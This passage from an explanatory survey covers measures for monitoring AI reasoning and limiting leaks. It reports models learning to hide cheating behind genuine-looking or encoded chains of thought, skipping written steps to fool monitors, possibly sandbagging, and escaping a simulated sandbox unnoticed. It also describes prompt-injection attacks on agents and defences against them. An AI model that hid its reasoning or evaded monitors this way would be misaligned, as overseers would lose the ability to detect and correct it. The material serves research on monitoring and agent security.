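In maths and formalisation, the models learned to write genuine-looking reasoning before a cheating answer even when nothing rewarded them for fooling the monitor. Rewarding them for fooling it made the monitor less accurate in all three tasks. Adding the mutual-information reward largely reversed this loss of accuracy and also reduced cheating. A likely reason is that a model that cheats openly loses the monitor's reward and one that cheats secretly loses the mutual-information reward, so honest work becomes the best way to earn all three rewards.

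The monitor's accuracy is less impressive than it looks because it depends heavily on how much cheating is left. With the mutual-information reward, a monitor that called every response honest would be right about 88% of the time in coding, 99% in maths and 74% in formalisation. The real monitor does only slightly better than this in coding, and worse in maths and formalisation. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the reward reduces cheating when training also includes a monitor, but much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the cheating that remains.

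In coding, only 71% of programs passed all three tests with this reward, compared with 78% when the reward depended on all three from the start. But developers often don't have the reliable test that the alternative requires.

The formalisation results also show that information about the output isn't enough to make a monitor accurate. The estimate of I(O;Z|X) was 0.023 for models that had learned to fool the monitor and 0.019 for models trained with an accurate reward, but the monitor judged 1% of the first group's responses correctly and 79% of the second's.

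### Irrelevant detail, copying and private codes

Fu and colleagues object that the reward can encourage information unrelated to what the monitor is looking for, which follows from the equation. For example, a model could earn the reward by writing at length about its choice of programming language. Anwar and colleagues prove in reply that if training only adds to the reasoning, an ideal monitor never gets worse at predicting any property of the output and gets better at predicting at least one. But that property may be trivial, and they acknowledge that training may also remove content.

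Copying the output into the reasoning is an even simpler way to earn the reward. In coding, no chain of thought contained the whole program. In maths, 76% contained the final answer, but so did 84% of those from models trained with an accurate reward, because people and models normally end a derivation with the answer. In formalisation, copying rose from 0% to 53%, but the model seems to have been writing drafts, since it sometimes corrected them before answering. Removing all copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any task, so copying doesn't explain the results.

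These models may just not have learned the trick. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions and told it about the reward. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice. The share was 55% when the prompt mentioned that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and 26% when the prompt described the estimate and how to exploit it. The prompt describing the estimate produced only 2% in a model trained without the reward, so the reward must have contributed. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the gaming made no meaningful difference to the estimate. That seems to understate the effect slightly, because the estimate was about a quarter higher with the prompt that mentioned the evaluator than with the ordinary one.

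A more serious problem is that the reward uses the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone else can follow the reasoning. In another experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model solved simple equations and earned extra reward if a monitor predicted that its answer would be wrong. The model learned to do some steps without writing them down, which fooled the monitor almost every time but reduced the model's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 60%.

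Adding the mutual-information reward had mixed results over five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out every step. In three, it wrote out more steps but sometimes included mistakes that it ignored when answering. In the last, which used a monitor that tolerated missing steps, it wrote encoded text that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had by far the highest estimate of mutual information, although the model also became very bad at solving equations. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, but they haven't tried it.

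### Information a reader can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited ability could learn from a text. A text in a simple cipher contains as much information as the original, but a reader who can't break the cipher can't tell what it says.

The same assumption makes it hard to explain why anyone reads a model's reasoning. In the framework above, the prompt and the output contain everything there is to know about Y, so an ideal monitor that sees the output gains nothing from the reasoning. Real monitors sometimes do better with the reasoning than with the output, because a stated plan to cheat is easier to notice than the trick in a long program.

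Usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues defined in 2020, takes the reader's limits into account. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, adapt it to any measure of success. For a class of readers $\mathcal V$ and a utility u, it is

$$I^u_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y \mid X) = U^u_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X,Z) - U^u_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

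Each U is the highest expected utility any reader in the class can achieve with the information listed, where X is now the question the reader has to answer. If the utility is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, usable information is the gain in accuracy from reading Z. Processing a text can't create mutual information, but it can create usable information, for example by decrypting a message or explaining what a program is for.

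### Comparing the model with a trusted reader

Steganography means hiding a message in text that looks innocent. The usual way to detect it is to look for differences from normal text, but nobody knows what normal reasoning looks like for a new model. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues instead measure who benefits from the text. They choose questions with known answers and give them to both the model and a trusted reader, first without the model's reasoning and then with it. Both have to answer immediately. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains:

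$$\Delta = I_{\text{model}} - I_{\text{reader}}.$$

If the reasoning raises the model's accuracy by 30 points and the reader's by 10, the gap is 20 points. Dividing this gap by the model's gain gives 2/3, the share of the usable information that the reader misses. Since the tester decides who sees the text, each gain is the average causal effect of the text on accuracy, for the model or the reader.

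In one test, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained a model to track a series of coin flips using code words, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. With the largest set of code words, a reader that didn't know the code missed 92% of the usable information, while one that knew half of the words missed 29%. With the smaller set, the reader missed less when given more time to think, because it increasingly worked out what the words meant.

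The gap also depends on what the reader is trying to learn from the reasoning. When a cipher scrambled the letters but left the digits alone, a reader could still get the answer to a maths problem almost as well as before, but could no longer notice remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode". An overseer who tested only the maths answers would have missed that loss.

A gap of zero also doesn't mean the text is harmless. In another test, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, and then to decide from the summary. The bias was visible in the text, and the trusted reader could predict the decision from the summary as well as the model could, so there was no positive gap.

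Differences in ability between the model and the reader can distort the measure in either direction. A weak reader may miss information that nobody tried to hide, which inflates the gap. It may also gain more from the text because it starts from a lower level, which makes the gap too small. If the model goes from 60% to 90% and the reader from 20% to 50%, both gain 30 points and the gap is zero, although the reader still gets half of the answers wrong. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues recommend comparing several readers of different ability. They also warn that a model could underperform on purpose to hide how much its reasoning helps it.

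### When models stop needing to write

All of these measures concern what a model writes, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than they expected. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

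This trend will probably continue as models improve. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

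This removes the guarantee that I(O;Z|X) is positive. A model that can't solve a task without written working has to write something that bears on its output. A model that can solve the task silently might still explain itself, but it doesn't have to. If it also controls what it writes, it can discuss the programming language at length without mentioning the cheating, which leaves I(O;Z|X) high and I(Y;Z|X) at zero. The mutual-information reward would still discourage a model from omitting everything that predicts its output. But a model that has silently settled on an answer could earn the reward by announcing it, and the monitor would learn what the model is about to do but not why.

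Watching only a model's actions doesn't fully replace reading its written reasoning. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, where the monitor saw only actions, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of all runs.

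The steganographic gap can be misleading because it shrinks as models get better at working without written reasoning. Suppose a model gets 50% of the questions right without its written reasoning and 80% with it, while the trusted reader goes from 50% to 60%. The gap is 30 − 10 = 20 points. If the next model gets 80% either way and its reasoning helps the reader as much as before, the gap is 0 − 10 = −10 points. The reader gains no more than before, and the model now does all of the useful reasoning where the reader can't see it, yet the lower gap looks like an improvement. An overseer should report the reader's own gain and the model's accuracy without written reasoning alongside the gap.

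## Limiting what a system can leak

Monitors benefit when a model's reasoning reveals more, but most AI systems hold information that outsiders shouldn't get. A chatbot's prompt may contain a password, its training data may include medical records, and an agent may have access to its user's email. To protect this information, an overseer needs an upper limit on how much it influences anything an outsider can see.

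Mutual information is an average, so it can be tiny even when a leak is serious. Suppose a chatbot has a random 64-bit key in its prompt and prints it in one conversation in a million. The mutual information between the key and a conversation is a millionth of 64 bits, or 0.000064 bits. But if the chatbot has a million conversations a day, somebody will get the key about once a day.

### Bits and guesses

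Security researchers call the study of such leaks quantitative information flow. The early consensus was to measure them by mutual information. Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that this gives poor protection against an attacker who wants to guess the secret, and Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduces the argument. Two programs each handle a secret number of 64 random bits:

- The first prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all 0, and otherwise prints 1.
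- The second always prints the last nine bits.

The first program reveals all 64 bits one time in eight, which contributes 8 bits on average. Printing 1 contributes another 0.17 bits because it rules out the secrets that end in three zeros. The total is about 8.2 bits, compared with 9 for the second program, so the second is worse by mutual information. Yet an attacker who sees the output can guess the secret correctly one time in eight with the first program, but only one time in 2⁵⁵ with the second.

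Smith therefore proposed measuring the gain in the attacker's chance of success. Let V be the probability of guessing the secret H in one try, before or after seeing the output O. The min-entropy leakage is

$$\log_2 \frac{V(H \mid O)}{V(H)}.$$

The first program raises the chance of guessing the secret from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about 2⁻³, a leak of 61 bits. The second raises it to 2⁻⁵⁵, a leak of 9 bits. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) attributes the difference between the two measures to their purposes. Mutual information measures how much information a channel can carry over many uses, but an attacker may see only one output.

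Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, replied that Smith's comparison depends on the secret being uniformly random. If the secret never ends in three zeros, for example, the first program reveals nothing and the second still leaks about 8.8 bits by either measure. Malacaria proved that one deterministic program leaks at least as much as another for every distribution of the secret only if it gives different outputs for every pair of secrets for which the other does. When that holds, mutual information and the chance of guessing correctly give the same ranking. Neither of Smith's programs meets this condition, so which one leaks more depends on how the secret is distributed.

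Channel capacity does not depend on the secret's distribution. For a deterministic program, it is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which gives 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second. But capacity still averages over randomness in the system. The chatbot's capacity is only 0.000064 bits, the same as its mutual information, because no choice of key makes it print the key more often. Its min-entropy leakage is 44 bits, because the attacker's chance of guessing the key rises from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about one in a million.

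Min-entropy leakage is also limited because it assumes that the attacker gains only by guessing the secret exactly on the first try, as lecture slides from École Polytechnique note. A third program of Smith's prints everything except the last three bits of the secret. It also leaks 61 bits by this measure, but an attacker allowed eight guesses will always succeed against it and usually fail against the first program. A generalisation called g-leakage lets the analyst specify what each guess is worth to the attacker, much as usable information accounts for what a reader can do with a text. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) shows that min-entropy leakage is the special case in which only an exact guess has any value.

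### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits every possible output instead of an average. It applies to a randomised procedure A that takes records from n people and publishes something about them. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every output o and any two sets of records that differ only in one person's record,

$$P[A(d_1,\dots,d_i,\dots,d_n)=o] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(d_1,\dots,d_i',\dots,d_n)=o].$$

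Randomised response, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions, is a simple example. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have a disease, and each person tells the truth with probability 0.75 and lies otherwise. Someone with the disease answers yes with probability 0.75, and someone without it answers yes with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

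If half of the population has the disease, each answer carries 0.19 bits about the person who gave it. If only 1% has it, each answer carries 0.008 bits, and the min-entropy leakage is zero because the best guess after a yes is still that the person is healthy. But ε is ln 3 in both cases. A yes triples the odds of disease in either population, raising the probability from 1% to 2.9% in the second.

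| System | Mutual information, bits | Capacity, bits | Min-entropy leakage, bits | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole secret one time in eight | 8.2 | 61 | 61 | Infinite |
| Always the last nine bits | 9 | 9 | 9 | Infinite |
| Key printed once in a million conversations | 0.000064 | 0.000064 | 44 | Infinite |
| Randomised response, half have the disease | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.1 |

The first three systems have an infinite ε because some outputs are possible with one secret and impossible with another. Differential privacy is therefore the only measure in the table by which the chatbot would fail however rarely it printed the key. It is also the least informative about how bad a failure is, since it doesn't distinguish the first program from the second.

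### Does differential privacy assume that records are independent?

Researchers have disagreed for years about what this guarantee means when people's records are related. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, use the example of Ada and her son Byron, who are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. To add numbers to their example, suppose either both have the disease or neither does, with equal probability, and both reply by randomised response.

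If both answers are yes, the odds that Ada has the disease rise by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, and the probability rises from 50% to 90%. The increase in the odds exceeds the apparent limit of 3 set by ε. Even if Ada stays out of the survey, a yes from Byron raises the probability that she has the disease to 75%.

Some researchers conclude that differential privacy has a hidden assumption. Liu and colleagues, quoted by Tschantz and colleagues, say that differentially private mechanisms assume independent records. Cuff and Yu say that the definition assumes an attacker who already knows every record but one. Either assumption would remove the problem. For instance, an attacker who knew Byron's status would already know Ada's.

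Tschantz and colleagues argue that the definition needs neither assumption, because it limits a causal effect. With $D_i$ for the answer that person i submits, they prove that differential privacy is equivalent to requiring

$$P(O=o \mid do(D_i=d)) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(O=o \mid do(D_i=d'))$$

for every person, every output and every possible population. Changing Ada's answer from outside doesn't change Byron's, so the effect of her answer stays within a factor of 3. Changing her genes would be different, since that would affect the output through both answers and could have twice the effect (2ε, or a factor of 9). The factor of 9 also appears if one only observes that Ada has the disease, because that is evidence about Byron.

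Both sides accept the same theorems, so the dispute is about what privacy should mean. Tschantz and colleagues seem right about the definition, since the limit on the effect of Ada's answer holds however the records are related. The limit assures Ada that her own answer will make little difference, which is what she needs to know to decide whether to take part. The critics are right that it doesn't stop people from learning about her disease. A regulator who wants to prevent that must limit the association, which requires assumptions about how people's records are related.

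### Memorised training data

For a language model, the records are training documents and the output is the trained model. A developer who hasn't trained with differential privacy can still measure how much a particular text affected the model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a definition that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, called counterfactual memorisation:

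$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = E_{S \ni x}\bigl[L(A(S),x)\bigr] - E_{S' \not\ni x}\bigl[L(A(S'),x)\bigr].$$

Here A(S) is a model trained on a random subset S of the data, and L measures how well that model predicts the text x. The first average is over models trained on x, and the second is over models that were not. The score is the average causal effect of including x in the training data.

The subtraction separates memorisation from ordinary learning. If models complete a famous proverb correctly 90% of the time whether or not they were trained on a certain document, the document's score is zero. If they complete a customer's phone number correctly 60% of the time when trained on the document and never when trained without it, the score is 0.6.

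Estimating the two averages usually takes many trained models, but *TRAP* (2026) shows that two can be enough for an unbiased estimate. The developer randomly splits the data in half, trains a model on each half in the same way, and compares the probabilities the two models assign to the text. The estimate from a single pair is noisy because it also depends on the random split and on randomness in training.

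When several documents contain the same text, each one's score understates their combined effect, as in leave-one-out retraining. If ten documents contain the same phone number and a model can recite it after training on any one of them, each document's score is only 1/512, or about 0.002, so an overseer should score them together. A per-document differential privacy guarantee has the same weakness, because the ε for all ten copies together can be up to ten times as large.

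Researchers also disagree on the right comparison. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter test, contextual memorisation, which counts a text as memorised only when the model predicts it better than a model trained without it does at any stage of training. Its score is never higher than the counterfactual one. Both scores adjust for how easy a text is to learn from other data, unlike older tests that use one fixed threshold for every text. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) applied the counterfactual score to several languages and found the clearest separation between training and test texts in English and the greatest overlap in French.

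These adjustments are useful for finding out why a model can output a piece of information, but less suitable for deciding whether the model is safe to release. A model that has learned a company's email format can output an employee's address that was not in its training data. The memorisation score is then zero, but the address still leaks. To catch such cases, a tester has to prompt the model for the information and check whether the output contains it.

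### Noninterference

The strictest requirement is that the secret make no difference at all. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer called this noninterference in 1982. In the notation of potential outcomes, a system satisfies it if

$$O_{H=h}(u) = O_{H=h'}(u)$$

for all secrets h and h′ and every background u, where O is everything the observer sees. Counterfactual dependence on the secret must therefore be absent in every possible case, including those that never come up in practice. A refusal counts as an output too. If a chatbot declines to discuss a patient's diagnosis only when there is one, the refusal gives it away.

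This version is too strict for systems with some randomness. In the earlier example of encryption by XOR, changing the text always changes the encrypted text, but an outsider without the key learns nothing. Probabilistic noninterference therefore requires only that each output have the same probability for every secret, which this encryption satisfies. Tschantz and colleagues observe that differential privacy reduces to the same requirement when ε is 0.

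Many useful systems can't meet even the weaker version. A password checker, for example, reveals a little about the password every time it rejects a guess. Developers have to decide how much leakage to accept, which is why measures such as min-entropy leakage exist.

One pair of runs can disprove noninterference in a deterministic system, but no number of runs can prove it. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) uses a related requirement to check whether the verdict of a security test depends on irrelevant details of the run's state. It compares how often changing such a detail changes the verdict with how often the verdict changes when the tester reruns the same case. According to the paper, a result of zero covers only the values that were tried. To rule out influence for all values, the developer has to build the system so that such influence can't occur.

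### Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's actions

The same definition also applies when a developer may want to keep an outsider's text from reaching an agent's actions, rather than keep secrets from reaching an observer. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a prompt injection, in this case an instruction to forward the user's mail to an attacker. Noninterference would require the agent to take the same actions whatever the untrusted emails contained.

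FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels all data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. Anything computed from untrusted data is also untrusted. Before a consequential action, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the action if it violates a policy, so the decision doesn't depend on a language model detecting an attack. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted instructions. With its policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic design when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when it used OpenAI's o1.

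Another design from 2025, CaMeL, goes further in separating the two kinds of text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as computer code.
2. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but can't give instructions to the first.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
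4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak. CaMeL marks a value as secret when a decision based on secret data changes it. But if the secret causes the program to skip a change, the value keeps its public label, even though its staying the same reveals something about the secret. Labels that follow a single run can miss this kind of leak because it depends on what would have happened with a different secret.

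They also found that CaMeL's loop for retrying failed plans runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. A policy can block or allow an attempt depending on one bit of a secret. Leaking one bit might be tolerable, but an attacker who can trigger the loop repeatedly could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. A limit on leakage therefore has to cover the total across all attempts.

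Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on correctly. They gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference. The theorem still allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. An agent's plan may also "endorse", or treat as trusted, some untrusted data. The agent writes the plan before it sees any real outside data, so an attacker can't influence which data the plan endorses.

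In tests with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This result is a little less impressive because two-thirds of the attacks needed actions that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. In the harder third, the agent resisted 421 of 423 attacks.

With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the new agent completed 75% of the tasks. CaMeL completed 67% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. There were only 16 different tasks, so the difference between 75% and 67% could easily be chance, but the policy checks clearly made CaMeL much less useful. Endorsement helps explain why the new agent did better. When Garby and colleagues removed it, the agent's completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

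Both successful attacks exploited endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the attack, but it couldn't have made a legitimate payment either. Noninterference is the wrong requirement for such a task, because the user wants the file to influence the action. Labels can't establish whether the instructions in the file are genuine, so someone has to judge that.

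*PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, has a similar limit. It hides untrusted memories from the agent until a person or an automated check approves them, and proves that two runs with the same visible history and random numbers lead to the same behaviour. It doesn't protect against harmful content that has been approved. *PACE* (2026), which controls agents' use of tools, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison but doesn't claim to achieve it.

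Information-flow designs can also protect the user's secrets from people who talk to the agent. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) put the checks outside the agent's conversation, so an outsider can't override them by persuading the agent. Their system labels private records by owner and inspects everything the agent tries to write or share. Across eight kinds of attack, it leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. It completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the most useful of the other defences they tested.

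The leakage isn't always zero, and one step still depends on a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record. That model doesn't see the conversation, so it is harder to mislead, but it can make mistakes. The leak rates are also averages over the attacks that Shim and colleagues tried, and a new attack could extract more.
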